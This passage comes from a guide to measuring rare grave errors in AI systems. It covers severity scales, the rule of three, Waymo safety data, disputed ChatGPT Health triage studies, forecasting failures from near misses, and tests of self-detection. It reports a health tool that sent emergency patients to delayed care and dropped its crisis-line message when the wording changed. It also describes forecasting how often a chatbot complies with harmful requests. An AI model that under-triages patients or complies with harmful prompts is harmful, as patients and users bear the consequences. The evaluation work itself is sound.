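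Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa tried to cancel out such biases by having five models score each answer and taking the median. One model's scores for social harm were about twice the five-model average, and another's scores for factual harm were less than half the average. The median limits the influence of one outlying model, but not a bias that most of the models share. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, found a shared bias in ratings of picture descriptions. People considered the wrong clothing colour much worse than the wrong age, while three of four models rated the two about equally. Human ratings are not a fixed standard either. An earlier study had found colour errors the most severe, whereas Sun and colleagues' participants ranked gender errors first.

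A more dangerous weakness is that AI judges miss omissions. Fox and colleagues gave them pairs of medical notes, one sound and one with a single error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on how they were set up. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. The judges did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions.

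Marking schemes written in advance can miss other serious errors. When Farrow and colleagues inserted errors into answers from three medical tests, the most common result was an unchanged score. Wrong doses were among the errors the schemes missed most often, although clinicians strongly agreed that they mattered. A low count of grave errors from an AI judge may therefore mean only that the judge missed them.

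### ERRORQUAKE: a large test of severity

*ERRORQUAKE*, published in June 2026 by Jason Wang, an independent researcher, used AI judges to compare the severity of errors made by 21 open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. An AI model wrote the 10,000 factual questions, on subjects such as law, history and finance. Two judges scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. If their scores were more than a point apart, a third judge also scored the answer, and the final score was the median of the three.

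| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | |
| 1 | Wrong detail in an essentially correct answer | Wrong middle name |
| 2 | Clearly false statement that most people would believe | Famous battle dated to the wrong year |
| 3 | Answer built around a wrong central claim | Wrong law cited |
| 4 | Largely invented answer, stated without doubt | Fictitious court case |

Wang described each model's tail with a formula from the study of earthquakes, where small tremors are common and large ones are rare:

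log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors of severity m or higher, a reflects the overall number of errors, and the slope b is how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. If b is 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a lower b means a larger share of errors are severe.

In the paper's central case, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of the questions, but b was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. This means that with each extra point of severity, errors would become about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Wang found that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for b that did not overlap.

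The paper's counts undermine the central case. Per million questions, DeepSeek made 4,261 errors scored 3 or more and Ministral made 4,260. Ministral made more errors scored 2 or more, about 100,000 compared with DeepSeek's 69,000. The slopes seem to differ because the method used a separate cutoff for each model and ignored errors below it. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope covers all errors scored 0.5 or more, while Ministral's covers only those scored 2.5 or more. With a cutoff of 0.5, Ministral's slope is 0.53, lower than DeepSeek's.

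Simple counts provide better evidence for Wang's main claim that equally accurate models can differ in how many severe errors they make. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had similar error rates (60.7% and 59.2%), but Llama made three times as many errors scored 3 or more (9,750 per million questions, compared with 3,252). Their slopes, b, were nearly the same (1.00 and 1.05), so comparing slopes would not have revealed the difference. Comparing such counts directly, Wang found 58 pairs of similarly accurate models that differed by more than chance would explain. An evaluator would do better to count the errors in the top grades than to fit a slope.

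However, the counts depend on unreliable judges. Agreement was 0.37 between single AI judges and 0.66 between single human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. One expert checked 340 answers that the AI judges had scored 2 and found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. That share ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the model, so harsh judging could make some models look worse than others. Wang says the 85 pairs came from human scores, but the main human study covered only 519 answers, and the AI judges' scores gave 31 pairs.

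Wang set criteria for several tests in advance and reports that some failed. The slope from easy questions was supposed to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, but the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models, and most were too low. The ranking of models by b was also mostly not preserved when Wang merged the nine possible scores into seven or five.

Wang also reported that larger models have heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and b, but the correlation reversed to +0.84 when Wang used the same cutoff of 1.5 for every model. Two of the smallest models made the most errors scored 3 or more. The study left out proprietary and reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about the strongest systems.

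The scale would not suit a decision about replacing someone, because it measures how misleading an answer is rather than how much harm it would do. An invented book scores 4, while the right drug at ten times the right dose might be classed as a wrong detail and score 1.

### Setting the weights and testing them

Grades only put errors in order, so the evaluator still has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one grave error, and cannot settle this with data. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa used judgement to weight their seven kinds of harm, and they recommend that ethicists and clinicians check the weights before anyone relies on them. The people who would suffer from the errors should have a say too.

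Weights from one field can give absurd results in another. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a study of software that reads text from images, includes a scheme that gives a minor error a weight of 0.6 and a critical one a weight of 1. With those weights, the invented machine from the first section would score 189 units of harm and the person 298, so the machine would look safer even though it made 27 uncaught grave errors and the person made four.

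An evaluator can test how much the results depend on the weights by changing them at random. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the digital resources available for different languages, multiplied each of its six weights by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 and repeated this 1,000 times. The overall ranking hardly changed, and its average correlation with the original was 0.99. But setting all the weights equal mostly erased the order within one group of languages with similar scores. The choice of weights therefore matters most when scores are close, as they may be when deciding whether AI should replace a person.

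The invented example passes this test easily. Changing both weights by up to half makes a grave error between 333 and 3,000 times as bad as a minor one, and the person does less harm than the machine at any ratio above about 9.6. The grades need a similar test. The machine would do no more harm than the person only if at least 23 of its 27 uncaught errors that raters graded as grave were really minor. If regrading two or three disputed errors would reverse the verdict, the evaluator needs more cases before deciding.

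## Estimating how often grave errors happen

An evaluator with a severity scale can start counting grave errors, but most tests are too small to show any. The machine in the invented example lets through 27 grave errors in every 10,000 cases, so a test of 100 cases would show none about three times in four. A clean result can mean that the system is safe or that the test was too small, and the evaluator can use simple arithmetic to work out how much it proves.

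### The rule of three

If a system makes no grave error in n independent cases, its true rate of grave errors is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from asking how bad a system could be and still get lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean result is 1 − p in one case and (1 − p)ⁿ in n cases. The limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

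(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

A hundred clean cases therefore show only that the rate is below 3%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but a system that makes a grave error in one case in 50 would still have a 13% chance of making none in 100 cases. The careful person in the invented example lets four grave errors through per 10,000 cases. To show that a machine does better, an evaluator needs 3 ÷ 0.0004 = 7,500 clean cases, and more if any grave errors turn up.

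| Grave errors in the test | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Cases needed to show a rate below 4 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 7,500 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 11,900 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 15,700 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 19,400 |

A test this strict also fails good systems. A machine with half the person's rate of grave errors, 2 in 10,000, would get through 7,500 cases without one only 22% of the time. To give such a machine a fair chance, an evaluator has to plan for more cases and allow a few errors.

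Published tests are often much smaller. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which a symptom checker recognised all ten emergencies. The shortcut is inexact with so few cases, and the full formula gives an upper limit of 26% for the miss rate. A tool that missed a quarter of all emergencies would still recognise all ten about 6% of the time.

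### Why repeated runs do not count as new cases

The rule works only if the cases are independent, meaning an error in one does not make an error in the next more likely. Running one case 100 times shows how the system handles that case but provides little evidence about any other, so it does not count as 100 independent cases.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 for under-triage, which means sending a patient to less urgent care than the condition requires. A supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, found no under-triage in 128 responses. If the responses were independent, the 95% upper limit on the under-triage rate would be 2.3%. But if the tool always treats the same emergency the same way, the test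 had effectively only four cases, and the limit is 53%.

The truth lies somewhere between, and a standard correction estimates where:

effective number of cases = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per case − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. It is 0 if runs of the same case are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if every run of a case has the same outcome. With 32 runs of each of four cases and a ρ of 0.5, the 128 responses give about as much information as eight independent cases.

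Copies of a model share flaws. Suppose a triage system always overlooks a dangerous side effect of one drug, and this matters in four of every 10,000 cases. Its rate of grave errors would be the same as the careful person's. But nurses make occasional mistakes on different patients, and a second nurse will often notice them. Every copy of the system would miss the side effect in every patient who had it, so a second opinion from another copy would not help. If doctors began prescribing the drug twice as often, the grave errors would double. If the test cases did not include the drug, even 7,500 clean results would not reveal the flaw.

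Once someone finds a shared flaw, a single fix can correct every copy of the AI, whereas a hospital has to retrain its nurses one by one.

### Waymo and the shortage of fatal crashes

Driving is a good test of the rule of three because the United States keeps records of road deaths and miles driven. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the report, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million.

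Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take five billion miles of driving to show a 20% improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive far enough before releasing the cars to the public. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin wrote that nothing about the calculation is out of date and that a Bayesian version, which starts from prior beliefs about the rate, would give similar results.

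Waymo reports that its driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, nearly RAND's 275 million, though as a taxi service and not as a test before release. That is about seven times the distance behind the figures Nielsen used. Waymo's published rates and reductions imply the following numbers.

| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
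| Crashes with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 (82% fewer) |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 (95% fewer) |
| Deaths | 3 to 4 | no separate figure |

The first two rows compare Waymo with people driving in the same areas. The last row uses the national rate of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). This rate is a rough guide because it covers all kinds of roads, including freeways.

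The evidence is strong for both injuries and serious crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. By the table for the rule of three, a system that had three serious crashes could reasonably have expected up to 7.8, which would still be 87% fewer than the human figure.

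Deaths are harder to compare than serious crashes because human drivers would have caused so few over this distance. Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious crashes but does not count them separately, and it acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. If its cars killed people at the human rate, there would be a 2% to 5% chance of no deaths in 271.3 million miles and an 11% to 20% chance of at most one. A record with no deaths would therefore just about show that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, but a record with one death would not be enough to show this.

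Waymo's advantage is larger for serious crashes than for injuries in general, which is encouraging. If its cars had fewer but worse crashes, the advantage would shrink as severity rose. Nielsen's assumption that deaths fall in proportion to injuries is still unproven, but this pattern makes it more plausible than it was at 39 million miles.

A percentage can be misleading without a count. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so Waymo's record of none is very unlikely to be luck. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

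Waymo also combines the miles driven by many versions of its software. This is reasonable for judging the service so far, but a new version could introduce a new flaw into every car that runs it.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

The main experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows how much can depend on a few cases. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms alone and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variations that changed details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had chosen the correct levels using medical guidelines.

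In clear emergencies, the tool under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 40% to 63%, but they came from four vignettes about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

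The tool almost always failed on asthma and usually succeeded on ketoacidosis, so ρ is about 0.6, and the 64 responses provide only about as much information as six independent emergencies would. The resulting interval is roughly 10% to 90%. Even this understates the uncertainty, because it treats asthma and ketoacidosis as a random sample of all emergencies.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same vignettes, using only one standard variation of each but changing the format. The original prompt included instructions to choose a letter and not to ask questions. For two other formats, the researchers rewrote the vignette as a patient might put it, and the model replied in its own words in one and with a single letter in the other.

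| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original study | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free reply | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
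| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Share under-triaged | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Two AI judges assigned the free replies to the four levels of urgency, and the ranges show where they disagreed. They classed every miss as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the replies about the symptom-only vignettes typically told the patient to be seen the same day and, for ketoacidosis, to go to the emergency department if a blood test result was high or the patient could not do the test. The scale had no level for same-day care, so the judges graded this advice the same as a two-day wait, even though waiting two days could do much more harm.

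Letting models reply freely can make them look better or worse. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on an asthma case they had written themselves, three recommended emergency care in every run when they could reply freely, but in no more than 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter. The researchers dropped an earlier claim that natural conversation improves triage. They note that each format produced a new reply, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

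Ramaswamy and colleagues showed a repeatable weakness in ChatGPT Health, a publicly released product. Its explanations for the asthma case identified a warning sign in the blood test but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. OpenAI needed to know about this weakness whatever the overall error rate was, because it could affect every user with similar symptoms. But the study did not show that the tool misses half of all emergencies.

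Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the rate changes greatly with the format, and that other leading models have much less of the weakness when given the original prompt. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they did not show that it is safe. In the original study's data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in the standard variation, so their 17% should be compared with 25%, not 52%. Their percentages also rest on the same four vignettes, and all eight errors behind the 17% came from the asthma case without test results.

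Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases the tool under-triaged, but a doctor who audited the replication did not think this one was necessarily an emergency. If that doctor is right, 28 of the 33 errors no longer count, leaving five in the 32 responses about ketoacidosis. A larger panel of doctors could settle the question better than more runs of the same vignettes.

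Neither study had nurses or doctors triage the vignettes under the same conditions, so even a reliable error rate for ChatGPT Health would not show whether it does better or worse than a person on a telephone helpline.

### Later triage studies

Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*. They work for the health technology company Verily and tested its own assistant, which uses an OpenAI model, on simulated patients. The assistant could ask a patient questions before giving advice. The researchers removed 26 duplicate or nearly identical cases, leaving 406 urgent ones, and counted each case once.

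The assistant under-triaged 28 of the 406 (6.9%), with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 9.8%. Verily had required in advance that the upper end of the interval be below 5%, so the assistant failed. To pass, it could have made at most 11 such errors (2.7%). Basing the pass mark on the upper end is sound because a company cannot pass by running a small test and getting lucky.

The 28 errors were probably not equally grave. The assistant sent 27 of these patients to non-urgent follow-up and told one to stay at home. It made only three of the errors in the 312 cases where every doctor agreed that the patient needed urgent care. The other 25 were in the 94 cases where at least one doctor disagreed, and some of them may reflect doubt about the right answer more than dangerous advice.

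Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, counted severe under-triage separately. They defined it as recommending care at least two levels less urgent than needed on a five-level scale, or recommending routine or delayed care in an emergency. On 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 made one such error (2%), Gemini 3.5 Flash made three (6%) and Grok 4.1 made five (10%). These differences could easily be due to chance, and ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 9%.

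The study also shows how an average over all questions can hide worse performance on the high-risk ones. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically acceptable answers to 96% of low-risk questions but only 78% of high-risk ones, and the other two models also did worse when the risk was higher.

There is much less evidence from real patients. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for studies of AI triage in everyday primary care and found only four, none of which tested machine learning or generative AI. Combining three of them gave an estimated under-triage rate of 5%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 92%. The estimate was imprecise despite covering more than 1,300 patients because the studies defined safe triage in different ways.

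### Looking for rare failures

An evaluator can learn more from each case by testing where grave errors are likely. Suppose 2% of a service's patients have an emergency and grave errors happen only to them. A sample of 7,500 ordinary cases would include about 150 emergencies, and the other 7,350 could not contain a grave error. The evaluator could instead test 150 different emergencies. If the system handled all of them correctly, its error rate would be below 3 ÷ 150 = 2% of emergencies, or 4 in 10,000 of all patients.

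The last step matters because an enriched test, one with extra difficult or dangerous cases, exaggerates how often errors happen in ordinary use. The conversion is:

overall rate = the sum, over kinds of case, of (share of ordinary cases × error rate for that kind)

Enrichment depends on knowing which cases are dangerous. It would miss a grave error in a case that looks routine, such as a repeat prescription that interacts badly with a new drug, so the test should also include a sample of ordinary cases.

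Rewording cases can expose a flaw that the original wording hides. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with a patient who had suicidal thoughts. In all 16 variations that described only symptoms, the tool displayed a message about a crisis line. When they added normal blood test results, which did not make the patient any safer, the message never appeared. Testing only one version would have suggested that the safeguard always works or that it never does.

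Someone has to check that reworded cases keep their original meaning. A doctor who reviewed the 60 rewritten vignettes in the replication found that eight had changed in urgency or content, and the researchers had to replace them. Reworded cases also don't count as independent cases. Ten versions of an asthma attack can show that a system is sensitive to wording, but they provide no evidence about how it handles strokes.

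Running the same case repeatedly can also reveal rare failures. If a system fails a case in one run out of 20, a single run will probably miss the failure, but by the rule of three, 60 runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Xiao and colleagues asked each question twice, ten days apart, and the two answers differed in a clinically important way for 6% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 15% with Grok 4.1.

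More repeats reveal more of these failures. Suppose a system always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of getting each of the other 20 wrong on any run. On a single attempt it averages 98%. If a question counts as passed only when all ten of ten runs are correct, the system will pass about seven of the 20, and its score will fall to about 87%.

The single-attempt figure is the better estimate of how often errors happen in ordinary use, because a person asks once and gets one answer. The 87% shows that the system can get at least 13 of the questions wrong, not that it gives wrong answers 13% of the time. If one of those questions could lead to a grave error, a correct first answer would be false reassurance, because a system with millions of users will receive the same question many times.

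### Forecasting failures from near misses

Even an enriched test may be too small for the rarest failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chatbot that complies with a harmful request once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably show no failures, but ten billion prompts from the public would produce about 100.

They build on a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025, which uses near misses instead of waiting for failures. The evaluator gives each test prompt a risk score for how close the system came to failing, such as the probability that it would give a harmful reply. The evaluator then takes the highest scores, fits a straight line and extends it to rarer prompts:

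log(share of prompts that score above s) ≈ a × s + b

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 scores above 4, one in 1,000 above 5 and one in 10,000 above 6. Such prompts become ten times rarer with each extra point, so if that trend continues, one in ten million will score above 9. If the system fails when the score exceeds 9, the evaluator can estimate the failure rate without having seen a failure.

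The forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The second assumption is especially risky, because a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test may still cause many failures in public use.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can make models look safer than they are. They took toxic prompts written by real users and scored each by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low. ERRORQUAKE's predictions of severe errors on hard questions, based on results on easy ones, were also mostly too low.

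Their solution is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group that stands in for the test and a large group that stands in for public use. They forecast the highest risk scores in the large group from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the error. A model could become predictable by becoming riskier. To discourage this, the training uses a prompt's score to adjust the model only when the adjustment would lower that score.

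In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training the model only to lower its risk. Both methods lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

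These results are promising, but the main experiments used simple games, and the largest language models trained had eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. An employer that buys access to a commercial model usually cannot retrain it and may not be able to see the probabilities used to calculate the risk scores, so the developer would have to do this work. The scores also measure only how close a model is to one chosen kind of failure. A developer could make password leaks very predictable and still have no forecast for fatal prescriptions because they never thought of a dangerous drug interaction.

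## Testing whether a system notices its own grave errors

The share of grave errors that go uncaught depends partly on how many the system detects itself. An evaluator has to test this detection directly, because a system can make very few errors and detect none of them.

### Five abilities behind self-detection

Self-detection depends on five abilities, and a system can have some without the others. The examples here use the system that handles repeat prescriptions.

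| Ability | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing beforehand that a case is too hard | Hands over a patient with failing kidneys before choosing a dose | Error rate on the cases it keeps |
| Noticing an error while making it | Stops halfway through writing a tenfold dose | Share of errors flagged before the order goes out |
| Finding an error on review | Rereads the order and sees the extra zero | Share of errors flagged, and false alarms |
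| Correcting an error | Changes 50 mg to 5 mg | Share of errors put right, and correct answers spoiled |
| Reporting or escalating an error | Tells the pharmacist that a wrong order has gone out | Share of noticed errors that reach a person in time |

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that one older language model noticed 82% of its wrong answers to maths problems but corrected only 27%. Another model noticed only 10% of its wrong answers but corrected 29%, perhaps because it solved the problems again and happened to get some right.

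Noticing an error prevents harm only if the system then acts on it. If it notices 80% of its grave errors but corrects or reports only half of those in time, the remaining 60% of its grave errors can still cause harm.

The evaluator should also record whether each flag came in time for someone to act on it. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied alarms for language models that get stuck repeating themselves. One rule checked whether a response had reached the maximum length. It scored almost perfectly on a standard measure, because every stuck response runs to the limit, but it could never give a warning before the failure began. For a prescription system, the flag must come while someone can still stop the patient from taking the drug.

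### Measures of confidence

Many tests ask a system how confident it is in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure calibration, or how well that confidence matches the results, the evaluator sorts the answers into bands of similar confidence:

calibration error = the sum, over bands, of (share of answers in the band × gap between average confidence and share correct)

A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. Discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones, needs a different measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct answers flagged as the cutoff for flagging changes. The area under it has a simple meaning:

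AUROC = the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better:

Brier score = the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

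Good calibration alone does not help anyone find the errors. Suppose two systems each get 9,500 of 10,000 cases right. The first outputs 95% confidence for every case. The second outputs 99% confidence for 9,000 cases and 59% for the other 1,000, and its accuracy in each group exactly matches its confidence.

| | Always says 95% | Says 99% or 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
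| Brier score | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| Error rate on the other 9,000 cases if it escalates its 1,000 least certain | 5% | 1% |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first doesn't indicate which 500 answers are wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that even a model that is always wrong can have a calibration error of zero by always reporting 0% confidence. The distinction matters in practice because Rabanser and colleagues found that recent AI agents had become better calibrated without always getting better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

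The last row of the table is one point on a curve that plots a system's error rate on the cases it handles alone against the share of cases it handles alone. The first system's curve is flat, while the second system's error rate falls as it escalates more of its uncertain cases.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested ways to decide which answers to show from a system that answers questions by searching a database. The system ran each question five times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the answer it would show. On one set of 983 questions, 7.4% of answers were wrong. Showing only answers that at least four of the five runs supported kept 90% of the answers and reduced the error rate to 4.5%. Extra automatic checks reduced the share shown to 74%, but the error rate only to 4.3%.

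### Catching most errors but few grave ones

All these measures count every error the same, so they have the same weakness as average accuracy. An evaluator also needs two simpler figures:

share of grave errors flagged = grave errors flagged ÷ all grave errors

false-alarm rate = correct answers flagged ÷ all correct answers

The machine in the invented example makes 270 minor errors and 30 grave ones. Suppose its developers improve its self-detection in one of two ways, and that someone acts on every flag in time.

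| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors flagged | 216 of 270 | 0 of 270 |
| Grave errors flagged | 3 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| All errors flagged | 73% | 9% |
| Units of harm | 27,054 | 3,270 |

Version A catches most of its errors but does almost as much harm as the original machine (27,270 units). Version B does less harm than the careful person (4,490 units), even though it catches few errors.

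If version A also flags 5% of its correct answers, its AUROC is 0.84 for all errors but only 0.53 for grave ones, barely better than chance. The evaluator should also calculate the AUROC with the grave errors as the only wrong answers.

Real systems may well notice some grades of error less often than others, because the kinds of error differ between grades. In *ERRORQUAKE*, 71% of the low-severity errors were mistakes in retrieving a fact, while 39% of the high-severity ones were fabrications. A system that is good at spotting a wrong date may not be as good at spotting a court case it has invented.

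Errors that come from misunderstanding the task are especially hard to notice. Venkat and Anjali give the example of a system asked to count the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical. It counts the rows that name the state in the location column and answers 2. The correct answer is 213, but the system misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The search runs properly and the arithmetic is right, so rechecking those steps would not reveal the error.

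### A test protocol

The test starts with a collection of known grave errors. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish three kinds of error: natural errors, which models make in ordinary use; provoked errors, which researchers cause by arranging the conditions; and artificial errors, which researchers write themselves. Natural errors are the best guide to real work, but the hypothetical machine would make only 30 grave ones in 10,000 cases, so most evaluators will have to plant some.

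To test error detection, Venkat and Anjali took correct answers and introduced one known error into each, such as the wrong time period. When the error changed the database search, they ran the altered search and had the model rewrite its answer to fit the new result, so that a contradiction between the text and the data wouldn't reveal the error. They also put the unaltered answers through the same checks, which withheld 33% to 42% of them. Some of the apparent success with planted errors therefore came from a general tendency to withhold answers.

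The evaluator then mixes the flawed work with sound work and asks the system to review it, without hinting that anything is wrong. The request could be "Check this order before it goes out," but not "Find the mistake," which reveals that there is one. The sound work is essential because a system that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Li's test of whether models noticed errors used only wrong answers, so the 82% may partly reflect a tendency to find fault.

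Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether a system notices its own errors. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding the word "Wait" reduced models' blind spot for their own errors by 89%. The evaluator should therefore use the instructions the system will have in real use. If nobody will ask the system to review its work, the evaluator should also test whether it flags errors without being asked.

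The evaluator then counts flags and false alarms, splitting the flags by severity grade. A flag should count only if it identifies the error, since nobody can act on a standard warning that AI can make mistakes. If the system produces confidence scores instead of flags, the evaluator has to choose the cutoff in advance, using other cases. De Negri and colleagues set a limit on false alarms, such as 5% of sound responses, and then use the lowest cutoff that stays within it.

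Thirty grave errors are too few for a firm result. The hypothetical machine has to catch 26 of its 30 grave errors to match the person, but if it flagged exactly 26 in a test, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 69% to 96%.

False alarms are also a problem. The machine gives 9,700 correct answers, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean 485 needless reviews to catch at most 30 grave errors. Staff who found nothing wrong 16 times out of 17 might stop looking closely.

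Finally, the evaluator repeats the review in a fresh session and with a different model. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output but catch the same errors when they appear to come from someone else. If a system flags an error only in a fresh session, it can catch the error, and the employer could make such a review routine. If only a different model flags the error, the first may lack the knowledge to catch it or may be repeating the same misunderstanding. If neither model flags it, a person has to do the checking. Review by a different model counts as a later check, not self-detection, but each error it catches reduces the uncaught share just as much.

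### How these tests can mislead

Planted errors tend to be easier to spot than natural ones. The database system's original checks withheld 70% to 100% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 44% of the model's own wrong answers. They also withheld 36% of its correct answers, so they were not much better than withholding answers at random. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a model was better at rejecting wrong answers it had not written, especially implausible ones, than its own.

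Making planted errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct themselves by training them on artificial errors. The training failed even though the artificial errors covered nearly all the kinds that the models made naturally. Because the study was about training, not testing, it is only indirect evidence. Until there is better evidence, an evaluator should report results for planted and natural errors separately and treat those for planted errors as optimistic.

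Natural errors can make a system look worse than it is, because an evaluator who collects them only from finished answers misses the ones the system fixed while writing. *Self-Correction Bench* notes that the score for unprompted correction is zero by construction on these errors, since any error left in a finished answer is one the system did not correct. Studies in which people record their own mistakes have the opposite bias, because people can record only the mistakes they notice. Where drafts and logs are available, the evaluator should check them for errors the system corrected.

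The people or models that mark the answers also make mistakes. When Venkat and Anjali re-marked a set of answers with a second version of their AI grader, the share marked correct rose from 73% to 83%. If a system had flagged an answer whose mark changed from wrong to correct, that flag would now count as a false alarm instead of a detected error.

Trivial flags can also make important ones harder to notice. The database system's original score penalised any unsupported remark, even one in the commentary around a correct figure. When the researchers limited the heaviest penalty to remarks about the answer itself, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.69.

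### Scoring a system that can decline to answer

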